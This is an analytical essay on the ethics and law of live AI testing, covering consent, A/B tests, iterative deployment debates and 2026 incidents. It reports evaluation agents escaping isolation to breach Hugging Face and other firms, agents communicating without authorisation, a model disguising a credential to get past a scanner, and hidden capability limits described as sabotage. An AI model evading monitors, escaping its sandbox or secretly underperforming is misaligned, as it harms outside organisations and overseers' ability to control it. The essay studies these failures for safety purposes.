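Developers rarely have a reliable figure for any of these possibilities, so they should consider them before doing the multiplication. If one is realistic, a low expected number of cases is not enough reason to proceed.

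### What the test would teach

A test can justify its harm only if some result would change what the developer does. Whether the small test is worthwhile also depends on what the developer would do without it. If the developer would otherwise release the new version to everyone, and would take just as long to withdraw it, the test reduces the cases of dangerous advice from 600 to 6. But if the developer could keep the old version in use and study the new version's replies without sending them to users, the test would harm 6 people to learn something the developer might have learned without harming them.

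By the rule of three, a live test with a 95 per cent chance of revealing a rare harm produces about three cases of it on average, however rare the harm is. A developer that could not accept three cases should therefore not look for the harm this way. A test small enough to be safe would probably produce no cases, which would not settle whether the system causes the harm.

The developer may still get part of the answer from live use. It can count how often users ask about stopping a medicine, then have the new version answer those questions without showing anyone its replies. Deployment simulation and shadow running both work this way, but they can miss rare problems. The audit by Williams and colleagues, for example, could not rule out a new misbehaviour as rare as 1 in 50,000 conversations. These methods also can't show what users would have done with the replies, because nobody reads them.

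### The dispute over learning from deployment

OpenAI argues that releasing imperfect systems, a practice it calls iterative deployment, helps make later ones safer. This argument depends on how it expects AI to progress. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, developers could practise for the jump only by treating current systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because people can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

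OpenAI argues that real use reveals misuse that theory and laboratory work would miss, and that it gives society time to adapt. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* adds that first-hand experience helps people take part in decisions about the technology. However, the company calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive, and says that some future risks may be unacceptable despite the benefits. In those cases, it would probably test the model in secure settings, and might restrict it to trusted users or release only its outputs.

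OpenAI's 2026 post on long-running models describes the method working as intended. A small internal group used a new model under monitoring, and the model did things that existing evaluations had not covered, such as disguising a login credential to get past a security scanner. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions, and restored limited access. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks that followed. This supports limited, monitored use, but it is weaker evidence about a release to millions of people, where a pause comes after far more exposure.

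Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the burden of proof in the company's *How we think about safety and alignment*. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought it subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If a developer counts only proven harm when calculating expected harm, it assigns zero to every danger that nobody has yet tested, and the riskiest experiments can appear harmless.

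Bostrom rejects trial and error for existential risks, which he defines as those where a bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters partly by suffering them and changing their habits. Nobody could do that after an existential disaster, so society would have to foresee such dangers and pay for prevention before the first failure.

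Bostrom's example is the first test of an atomic bomb. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. Likewise, a harmless result from a live test of an AI system does not show that the developer was right to run it.

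Bostrom's argument does not rule out ordinary live tests, since a chat assistant that confirms mistakes about flu does not threaten humanity. But it matters here if lessons from such systems fail to carry over to more dangerous ones. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that these lessons may not carry over. He says developers must get alignment, the match between an AI's goals and what people want, right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they operate a system so capable that it would kill everyone if misaligned. He thinks people would solve the problem if they had unlimited retries.

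In the copy of the essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky grants that developers can learn from weaker systems. But some problems may appear only in more capable systems, or return after an early repair seemed to fix them. His main example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. Developers cannot test a repair for such deception on a system too weak to attempt it. Researchers could try to create such problems early, but they would have to foresee the dangerous ones, reproduce them accurately and find repairs that still work in a stronger system.

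Two weeks later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that there may be a first critical try but denies that this prevents useful learning beforehand, and he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. He expects developers to train systems continuously as their abilities grow, with no single leap from weak to strong. He also expects that before an AI could overpower humanity with exotic technology, other AIs would already have caused harm in more ordinary ways or greatly advanced research. He doubts that a system could hide its abilities for long, because training rewards impressive work. And he thinks researchers can study deception before they have to rely on a dangerous system to behave well.

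Christiano is still uneasy, because he thinks an AI takeover could be abrupt and the world could change beyond recognition within years, or even months, of AI having a large impact. Companies can also build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it. He expects that people will have to settle some of the most important questions by careful reasoning, with less experience to draw on than usual.

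Much of the disagreement is about whether small, recoverable failures come before large ones. If they do, a limited release can reveal a problem while it is still easy to repair. If the worst failures happen without smaller ones first, a long run of successful releases could make developers more confident just before a disaster. An early warning helps only if someone recognises it and repairs the cause. A developer that trains away the visible symptom may stop seeing the warning while the system remains dangerous.

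### Tests that reached outsiders in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, as agents that use tools to carry out long tasks. Agents that should have stayed isolated broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, but was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data.

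Hugging Face had to investigate an attack that came from a test it had no part in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent also gained a foothold in an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The agents compromised some of OpenAI's research systems too, but OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

The agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI received the security alert that led it to the agents on 19 July, and connected the agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and found them already revoked. The example above allowed three days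 for detection and rollback, which would have been too optimistic here.

OpenAI stopped the active evaluation runs and quarantined the weights (the stored numbers that make up a model) of the model most responsible. It then paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI said that the work on safeguards had brought significant costs and delays to its research. OpenAI, which ran the test, bore these costs, but they did not undo the harm to Hugging Face.

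OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic looked through more than 141,000 runs, as Fortune (2026) reported, and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic began its review and suspended all cyber evaluations on 23 July, had identified the three incidents by 24 July, and notified the organisations on 27 July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, also mentions a temporary halt in AI training.

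The earliest of these breaches went undetected for about three months. If a fault in the chat assistant lasted 90 days instead of three, the 6 expected cases would become 180 and the 600 would become 18,000.

Public bodies also run evaluations that can reach outside systems. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 122 runs with live internet access. Internet access can bring outside people and organisations into a test even when the test has no users.

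These were all evaluations rather than tests on users, so they do not measure how often a deployed assistant harms the people who talk to it. But they show that a list of participants can be a poor guide to who is at risk. A system that can send messages, change files or log in to other services may affect anyone it can reach. If a chat assistant only writes text, the developer can start by counting conversations. With an agent, the developer also has to count the outside systems the agent can reach and ask what it could do to each.

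An evaluation may be more dangerous than ordinary use, because developers sometimes remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. OpenAI later tested how readily a model compromised infrastructure during this kind of evaluation, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Moving a test from live users into a laboratory therefore does not by itself make it safe.

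The Hugging Face case is also relevant to the dispute over early warnings. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised communication between agents and forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents caused an outage, and staff repaired the affected service and resumed the evaluations. The leaders handling the outage did not understand what the agents' communication meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

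This is some evidence for Christiano's expectation that smaller failures come first, and it also supports his concern that developers can continue without solving the underlying problem. It does not show whether a more capable system would give such warnings. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but according to Fortune (2026), it limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the warnings in May and the last days before OpenAI noticed the attack.

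OpenAI now requires a monitor to read the written reasoning of its more capable models during training and evaluations that involve tools. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it had improved its monitors for the investigation using what it knew about the incident, so they may be slower to catch an unfamiliar failure.

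### When to refuse a live test

A developer should refuse to expose users to a test that shows any of the signs in the table, unless the developer can change the test to remove them. Another method can usually answer at least part of the question.

| Sign | Substitute |
|---|---|
| A single case would be unacceptable | Experts play the part of users and try to provoke the harm, without acting on the replies |
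| The harm could spread after rollback | Deployment simulation, with nobody outside the study receiving the new replies |
| The system could interfere with monitoring or prevent its own shutdown | A weaker version in an isolated environment, with independent monitoring and a shutdown the system cannot reach |
| The system could damage services whose owners have not agreed to take part | Imitation services with no connection to the real ones |
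| The harm would probably appear only after the test had ended | Long-term study of people who already use comparable systems |
| A safer design would answer the same question | That design, such as shadow running for a new filter |
| No possible result would change the decision | No test |

The developer should redo the calculation for the substitute and include the possibility that its isolation fails. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had tested and validated the environment before the agents escaped from it. A second, independent barrier can reduce this risk, as can giving the model no real credentials and having someone available at any hour to stop the run.

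Testing with trusted users is a useful intermediate step if the danger comes mainly from deliberate misuse, because the developer can choose people who are unlikely to attempt it. It offers less protection when the model itself may do something nobody asked for. OpenAI had to pause access to its long-running model even though its users were inside the company.

If the risk can't be measured without a live test, a developer can keep the old version, release the new one without the dangerous tool, or wait until it has better safeguards. Any of these may deprive users of real benefits. The developer should weigh that loss, but it does not have to expose people to a terminal harm just because it has no other way to measure the risk.

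## Consent, fair treatment and the law

A developer can keep the expected harm of a live test low and still treat the people in it badly. Users come to the assistant for help with a recipe or a tax form. Most don't know that a researcher might read the conversation, or that other users are getting answers from a different version.

Research ethics in the United States mostly starts from the Belmont Report, which a government commission published in 1979 after the scandal over the Tuskegee study. In that study, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. The commission set out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide what happens to them, and protecting those who can't decide for themselves. Beneficence means keeping harm low and making sure the expected benefit justifies the risk. Justice means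 that one group shouldn't bear the risks of research while another gets the benefits. A developer that tested doubtful versions on users of its free service, and gave paying customers only the versions that passed, would violate the principle of justice even if it harmed very few people.

Doctors also require equipoise for randomised trials, meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that this should mean disagreement among informed experts, since an individual doctor nearly always has a hunch.

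Equipoise is hard to apply to safety tests, because developers often run them when someone suspects that the new version is worse. It requires uncertainty about which version is better for users overall. If the new assistant answers medical questions more accurately but may agree too readily with false beliefs, informed people can reasonably disagree about which version is better, and random assignment is fair to both groups. If the developer already has good evidence that the new version is worse overall, it should not give that version to anyone. The split between early users and expert testers over OpenAI's agreeable GPT-4o update came close to equipoise and was a reason to run a small comparison before the full release. Once results clearly favour one version, the developer can't keep assigning people to the other.

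Equipoise doesn't make consent unnecessary. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) mentions a trial that compared removing a whole breast with removing only the tumour. Even if experts could not tell which treatment worked better against the cancer, many women probably had strong preferences about the side effects.

### How much to tell users, and when to ask

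A developer can choose among six levels of notice and consent, and the table puts them in order from the least demanding.

| Choice | What users get | What can justify it |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | Nothing | The developer could properly give either version to everyone, and nothing serious could plausibly go wrong |
| General terms of service | A line in the terms about testing and research | Routine measurement of logs and small changes, with good protection for private data |
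| Specific notice | A message that a test is running, what it changes and for how long | Users rely on the feature and could be misled by a silent change |
| Opt-out | The same message and a simple way to refuse | Some users have good reasons to refuse, but the test needs nearly everyone |
| Opt-in | No part in the test unless they choose it | The test adds risk or collects sensitive information beyond ordinary use |
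| Full informed consent | An explanation of the purpose, risks and alternatives, a check that they understood, and the right to leave | The risk is serious, or researchers will follow people closely for weeks |

Most online companies stay in the first two rows. According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, social media platforms don't ask users to consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them about the tests. Most of these tests compare messages or formats, so the risk is usually minimal. Similarly, *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* points out that evaluators in medicine may treat a minor change to usual care as quality improvement rather than research.

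Ethics boards sometimes accept this reasoning too. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* reports an experiment that compared advertisements for Covid-19 vaccination in six countries without asking the people who saw them for consent. The board at the University of Texas at Austin approved it because the platform handled all contact with users and the researchers saw only grouped figures. Those conditions protect privacy, but they don't address how an advertisement might affect the person who sees it. For an assistant that gives people advice, that effect is often a larger concern than privacy.

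General terms of service are a weak form of consent. Consent requires information, understanding and a free choice, and a line about "research" in a document few people open provides very little of any of them. The terms can make testing less surprising, but they aren't evidence that a user agreed to a particular test.

A visible notice and a setting that lets users stay on the old version would probably be enough for the comparison between the old and new versions of the chat assistant, provided both had passed the tests before release. If the developer also wants to ask users whether they have stopped taking a medicine, it should invite them to opt in, as researchers do in long trials with consenting participants.

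### Five cases

In January 2012, Facebook altered some users' News Feeds for a week to find out whether emotions spread through a social network. It hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results for 689,003 people in June 2014, in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive and more negative ones, and the opposite happened in the other group. The average effects were tiny, at most about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, but they could hide larger effects on a few depressed users, and the study included no step to identify such users.

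Critics of Facebook's emotional contagion study objected mainly that users had agreed to nothing beyond the standard terms of service and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the study, as Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* recounts. The paper, quoted in Research Live's *Emotion proves contagious on Facebook*, had claimed that accepting Facebook's data use policy amounted to informed consent. But Forbes reported in 2014 that Facebook had added "research" to that policy four months after the experiment. PNAS, which had published the study, soon issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that raised questions about informed consent and the chance to opt out. Scholars remain divided. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* describes one scholar who defended the study and called for more like it, but itself takes the view that Facebook manipulated and harmed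 the participants.

Koko, an online service on which users send one another short messages of emotional support, ran an experiment involving people who were already in distress. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that it had supported about 4,000 people with the help of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Helpers could ask the model for a draft and then send, edit or discard it. Recipients rated messages written with the model more highly than messages people wrote alone, and response times halved. But Koko withdrew the feature because, Morris wrote, the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them.

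Many readers took this to mean that Koko had told people in distress about the AI only afterwards, and they objected to the lack of consent and ethics review. Morris replied that the feature was opt-in and that everyone knew about it while it was live. A protocol written and reviewed beforehand would have made clear what recipients knew. It might also have improved the evidence, because helpers chose which drafts to send and the higher ratings may partly reflect their choices.

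Researchers at the University of Zurich deceived users outright. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used language models to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where people invite others to argue with them. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts posed as people with specific backgrounds, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, another model first guessed the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. In their prompts, the researchers also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

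The researchers told the moderators about the study only after collecting the data, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the study unrealistic, that it was important to understand persuasion by AI, and that a person had checked every comment. The university's ethics committee had advised them to justify the method better, to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the outcry, the university issued a formal warning and the researchers decided not to publish. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using past posts from the same forum without posting anything there. A safer design was therefore available for at least part of the question.

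In March 2026, paying customers, including a developer who writes as ramoz (*Please do not A/B test my workflow*, 2026), objected to experiments on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The experiments changed its "plan mode", in which Claude Code outlines its approach and the user approves or rejects the outline before it writes any code. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* describes four variants found in the program's code. The strictest capped plans at 40 lines and removed the background and explanatory prose. The tool recorded each plan's length, the variant and whether the user approved the plan. Users received no notice and had no way to opt out.

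One programmer who replied to ramoz thought it "a little much" to call this silent experimentation. The programmer objected to the test's design rather than the principle, because the test seemed to make the tool much less effective. The design does look weak as a safety test. A user might approve a short plan because it is clear or because it leaves out the step that would have worried her, and approval records don't show which. Users read the plan to catch the tool's mistakes, so a developer that shortens it without telling them also weakens that safeguard.

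Claude Fable 5 drew similar objections in June 2026, although nobody was running an experiment. Anthropic had disclosed in the model's 319-page system card that it would deliberately give weaker help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that users would see no sign of this, whereas requests about cybersecurity or biology visibly switched to a less powerful model. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers and developers called the policy secret sabotage. Anthropic apologised the day after the release and said it would make the limits visible.

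Anthropic applied the hidden limits as a safeguard, based on the content of a request, without random assignment or a comparison group. But they show why users care about notice even when nobody is experimenting on them. At 10 million conversations a day, 0.03 per cent would be 3,000 conversations in which a user might blame her own work for the model's poor answer. A user who didn't know about the limits also couldn't report a false alarm, so the developer would lose a source of evidence about the safeguard's errors.

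*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it had hidden the limits. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build well because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. It concluded that hiding the limits had been "the wrong tradeoff". A developer can tell users when a safeguard has affected their answer and still keep its details secret to make it harder to evade.

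### The case for testing without asking

Companies often change their products without asking users. If a developer may give a new version to everyone, it is hard to see why it needs permission to give it to half of its users and compare the results. On this view, releasing an untested version to everyone is also an experiment on users, but people learn little from it.

Meyer and colleagues found that many people don't see it this way. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, they described a decision and asked how appropriate it was. In one story, a hospital director wants doctors to remember the safety steps that prevent infections. Some participants read that he had the steps printed on every doctor's badge, others that he put up posters, and others that he assigned patients at random to one or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the badges 3.93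 and the posters 4.35, but the experiment only 2.74. Health-care professionals reacted in much the same way.

Participants' reasons were inconsistent. In the four studies where the researchers coded written explanations, 18 per cent of those who judged an experiment complained that the people affected had not consented or been told. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who judged a policy did so, although nobody had asked the people affected in those stories either. Meyer and colleagues think such objections can lead organisations to skip useful tests or run them in secret. Pearson Education, for example, faced criticism for varying the encouraging messages in its teaching software, but the test showed that students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. In the talk *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer (2019) went further and argued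 that organisations with captive audiences often have an ethical obligation to experiment.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that participants might have disliked one of the policies rather than the experiment itself. In their example, an experiment serves people a dessert with either dairy or peanuts. If 30 per cent of people can't eat dairy and a different 30 per cent can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30 per cent, but the experiment is unacceptable to 60 per cent, even if nobody objects to experiments. They re-analysed seven of the scenarios and estimated how people would have rated the policy they liked less. That policy scored 3.44 and the experiment 3.48, so people rated the two about the same. They also thought the hospital scenario made an unfair comparison, because only in the experiment does the director know of two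 ways to save lives and withhold one from each patient.

To settle this, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. Across five scenarios, 24 per cent objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the dessert explanation can't account for. But while 44 per cent ranked the experiment worst of the three options, 37 per cent ranked it best.

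Later work has not ended the dispute. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, reported seven replications with 5,200 participants and found too little evidence of a common pattern. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that this conclusion went far beyond the findings, because the replications changed many details at once and their longer descriptions might have made participants less attentive.

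People's choices may also differ from their moral judgements. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025), only 39 per cent of German participants thought an experiment was the morally best way to run a programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. When another group knew that their choice might decide what happened to 200 real households, 72 per cent chose the experiment. This is good evidence that people can support a test despite moral unease. Little can be inferred about consent, however, because the participants were choosing for other people and could earn money by using what they learned from the experiment.

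The ethical argument doesn't depend on how many people dislike experiments. If both versions are acceptable and the developer would release either one to everyone, random assignment adds no danger. Meyer and colleagues accept that people may reasonably insist on consent before an organisation imposes something untested. The inconsistency of objecting to experiments but not to ordinary releases could therefore be a reason to ask for consent more often before releases, rather than less often before experiments.

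A general release also differs in practice from a secret test. When everyone gets shorter plans, users can compare experiences, complain together or switch to another product, but when a secret test randomly gives two colleagues different plans, neither knows that anything has changed. A short notice to users removes most of this difference and has few drawbacks.

The argument fails completely when one of the versions would be wrong on its own. Dietvorst and colleagues think this is why the famous cases were controversial. The dating site OkCupid told some users they were good matches when its own scores showed they weren't, which would have been objectionable even without an experiment. Inventing a trauma counsellor to win an argument would also be objectionable without one.

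### What asking does to the result

Asking for consent changes who takes part. Meyer and colleagues warn that people who dislike experiments are less likely to volunteer and more likely to drop out, so the group studied differs from the wider population.

Testing only volunteers could reverse the answer for the chat assistant. Suppose a tenth of users often bring false beliefs, and the assistant endorses a false belief in 1 of every 100 of their conversations and 1 of every 10,000 of everyone else's. If all users talk to it equally often, the overall rate is about 0.11 per cent, above the 0.1 per cent limit. If the first group is half as likely to volunteer as other users, they make up about 5 per cent of the volunteers. The measured rate is then about 0.06 per cent, and the version passes because the people most at risk are underrepresented. Random assignment among the volunteers doesn't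 fix this, since it gives a fair comparison only for people like them.

Asking for consent can also change users' behaviour. A user who learns that the developer is studying false beliefs may check her facts more carefully. Researchers call this reaction to being studied the Hawthorne effect. A developer can measure it by adding a group that is told about the study but doesn't receive the treatment. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes a study in which some US state legislators received a letter about the risk that fact-checkers would expose false statements, others received a neutral letter saying that researchers were studying politicians' accuracy, and others received no letter. The difference in behaviour between the neutral-letter and no-letter groups shows the effect of being watched.

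These are good reasons to avoid describing the hypothesis in advance, but they rarely justify telling users nothing. A developer can announce that it is comparing versions, let people refuse, and explain the purpose when the test ends. It can also count the people who opt out and, if privacy rules allow, compare their earlier conversations with everyone else's. An opt-out test usually leaves out far fewer people than an opt-in one.

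The developer can also ask a small, varied panel of users about a planned test before running it on others. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* argues for involving users in this way. If most of the panel would be angry to learn of the test afterwards, the developer should change it. The panel can't consent for anyone else, but it is a better guide than the intuitions of the team that wants the result. Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling people "we don’t know if A or B is better" and asking them to help find out, which would suit an assistant as well as a hospital.

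### Children, users in crisis and missing safeguards

Children can't give informed consent. US rules for federally funded research generally require a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's own agreement. The developer of a chat assistant often doesn't know which users are children, so it should exclude from the test any account that belongs, or probably belongs, to a minor. But if the developer then releases the new version to everyone, children get a version that hasn't been tested on them. The developer can reduce that risk by testing with adults first, keeping children's accounts on the older version for longer, and closely monitoring children's first weeks of use.

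A user who writes that she wants to die cannot be expected to weigh up a notice about an experiment. The developer should give her the best-supported response it has, whichever version she would otherwise have received. But if it removes every conversation that turns to suicide from the results, it may delete evidence that the new version makes some users more desperate. It should base exclusions only on what users write before the first reply, and count later crises in both groups, even after it has moved the users in crisis to the best-supported response.

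A control group without a safeguard is harder to defend. Suppose that without a filter, an assistant would give instructions for self-harm in 200 conversations a day, and the filter stops 180 of them. If the developer switches the filter off for 5 per cent of users for 20 days, the assistant gives that group the instructions in about 200 conversations instead of 20. The test causes about 180 extra cases to show that the filter works, and it lacks equipoise because the developer already had good reason to think so.

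A developer can usually test a safeguard without leaving anyone unprotected. To see what a filter prevents, the developer can let the assistant write a reply to each blocked request, withhold it from the user and have a grader check it. To judge a new filter, the developer can compare it with the old one. A developer should delay a safeguard for some users only if it really can't give it to everyone at once, perhaps because human reviewers have to handle the alerts. Introducing the safeguard in random order is then fair and also creates a temporary control group.

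### When monitoring finds someone in danger

A developer that reads users' conversations may learn that someone is about to be hurt. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. A research team that reads a random sample will therefore come across such conversations, and it needs to decide beforehand how to respond.

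The usual research log is badly suited to helping users in urgent need, because analysts may read a conversation a week late and good privacy engineering removes the user's name. A developer should therefore run a separate detector on current conversations, with staff who can respond at any hour. Researchers who find a case the detector missed need a way to pass it to a small team that is allowed to identify the account.

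Deciding what that team should do is difficult. Suppose 100 of the assistant's 10 million daily conversations contain a credible plan to hurt someone. A detector that finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the rest produces about 1,090 alerts a day, more than nine in ten of them false. Passing them all to the police would send officers after about a thousand innocent people a day, including novelists and frightened people asking for advice. It would also lead users to hide what they are thinking. So people have to review the alerts, and the developer needs a threshold for reporting one to an outsider.

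The threshold for reporting a user can also be too high. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account after its systems flagged conversations about violence. The company considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the case did not meet its standard of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented this, and one case doesn't establish the right threshold. But closing an account stops the company from seeing what the user does next without making anyone safer, so the company should decide separately whether to ban the user and whether to issue a warning.

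When a user may be at risk of suicide, the AI system can usually respond first within the conversation by providing a crisis line, encouraging the user to contact someone nearby and giving no further help with methods. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. Therapists in many US states have a duty to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, but it is much less clear whether AI developers have a comparable duty.

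### The law in late 2026

The EU's AI Act directly regulates some live tests, mainly those of systems it classes as high-risk, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A general chat assistant isn't usually classed as high-risk, but it can become part of a high-risk system if a customer builds a recruitment tool on it.

Article 60 allows a provider to test certain high-risk systems on real people before putting them on the market. The provider must submit a plan to the national authority, and if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The test must last no longer than necessary, up to six months, with a possible extension of six more. The provider must protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

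Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent before the test. The provider has to explain the test's purpose, conditions, duration and possible inconvenience, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason, and can demand that the provider delete their data. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement where asking for consent would prevent the test. An ordinary A/B test between two versions already on the market falls outside both articles.

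Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, a provider must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. A developer that rolls back a version after a death should therefore keep an exact copy of the withdrawn version.

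The Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since Articles 72 and 73 depend on the high-risk category, they will probably have little practical effect until then. The European Commission's original proposal also extended Article 60 to more regulated products and replaced a binding template for monitoring plans with guidance. Anyone planning a test would need to check whether the adopted text kept these changes. Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

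European data protection law applies much more widely, covering any use of personal data by a company, whatever the level of risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using conversations, such as consent or a legitimate interest that users' rights don't outweigh. It treats scientific research as compatible with a company's original purpose for collecting the data, as long as there are safeguards such as replacing names with codes. Privately funded research can count, but European regulators expect it to follow the methods and ethical standards of its field, so a product test without a protocol or review is unlikely to qualify.

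The GDPR has stricter rules for information about health, religion, politics and sex life, and chat logs contain a lot of it. A user who mentions her depression while asking for a recipe has put health data in the log. The company then needs a further justification for using it, such as her explicit consent or a law that permits the research. The company must also tell users clearly how it uses their data, and they can object to uses it justifies by its legitimate interests.

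In the United States, the main rules on human research, known as the Common Rule, apply to studies that federal agencies conduct or fund, and to other studies at some institutions that have promised to follow the rules more widely. They define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The rules therefore usually don't cover a company that pays for its own product test. PNAS noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, though the journal's own policy required it. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its review board had no jurisdiction because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

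Involving a university or a federal grant can bring a company's test under the Common Rule. Even then, a review board may waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Maryland is an exception among the states because its law extends the federal standards to all research on people there, whoever pays for it. Companies nationwide must also avoid deceptive practices, so a promise in a privacy policy can limit a test that the Common Rule doesn't cover. In Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm*, the retired researcher John Noble said the system was based on a 1970s model and becoming outdated.

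### A checklist for an ethics review

Someone other than the team that wants the result should answer these questions before the test begins. Journal editors ask some of them about online studies, as *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research* describes, but only after the participants have taken part.

- Would each version be acceptable if everyone received it?
- Do informed people really disagree about which version is better for users?
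- What will users know, and would a varied panel of them be angry to learn the rest later?
- Can users refuse without losing the service? If not, why not?
- Does the test involve a false statement or a hidden identity?
- How will the developer keep out children and people in crisis without hiding harm to them?
- Does anyone lose a safeguard that probably works?
- Who responds, and how fast, if a conversation shows that someone is in danger?
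- Which laws apply in each country where participants live, and what is the legal basis for using their conversations?
- When will participants learn the result?

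## Measuring how often harm occurs in live conversations

Passive monitoring imposes less on users than any other live design, because everyone gets the reply they would have got anyway. The developer defines the behaviour, has a grader label a random sample of conversations, checks the grader against human labels, corrects the count for the grader's errors and reports a range. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that researchers commonly report a grader's raw output with neither a correction nor a confidence interval. For a rare harm, the raw figure can be several times too high, and sometimes every case it counts is a grader error.

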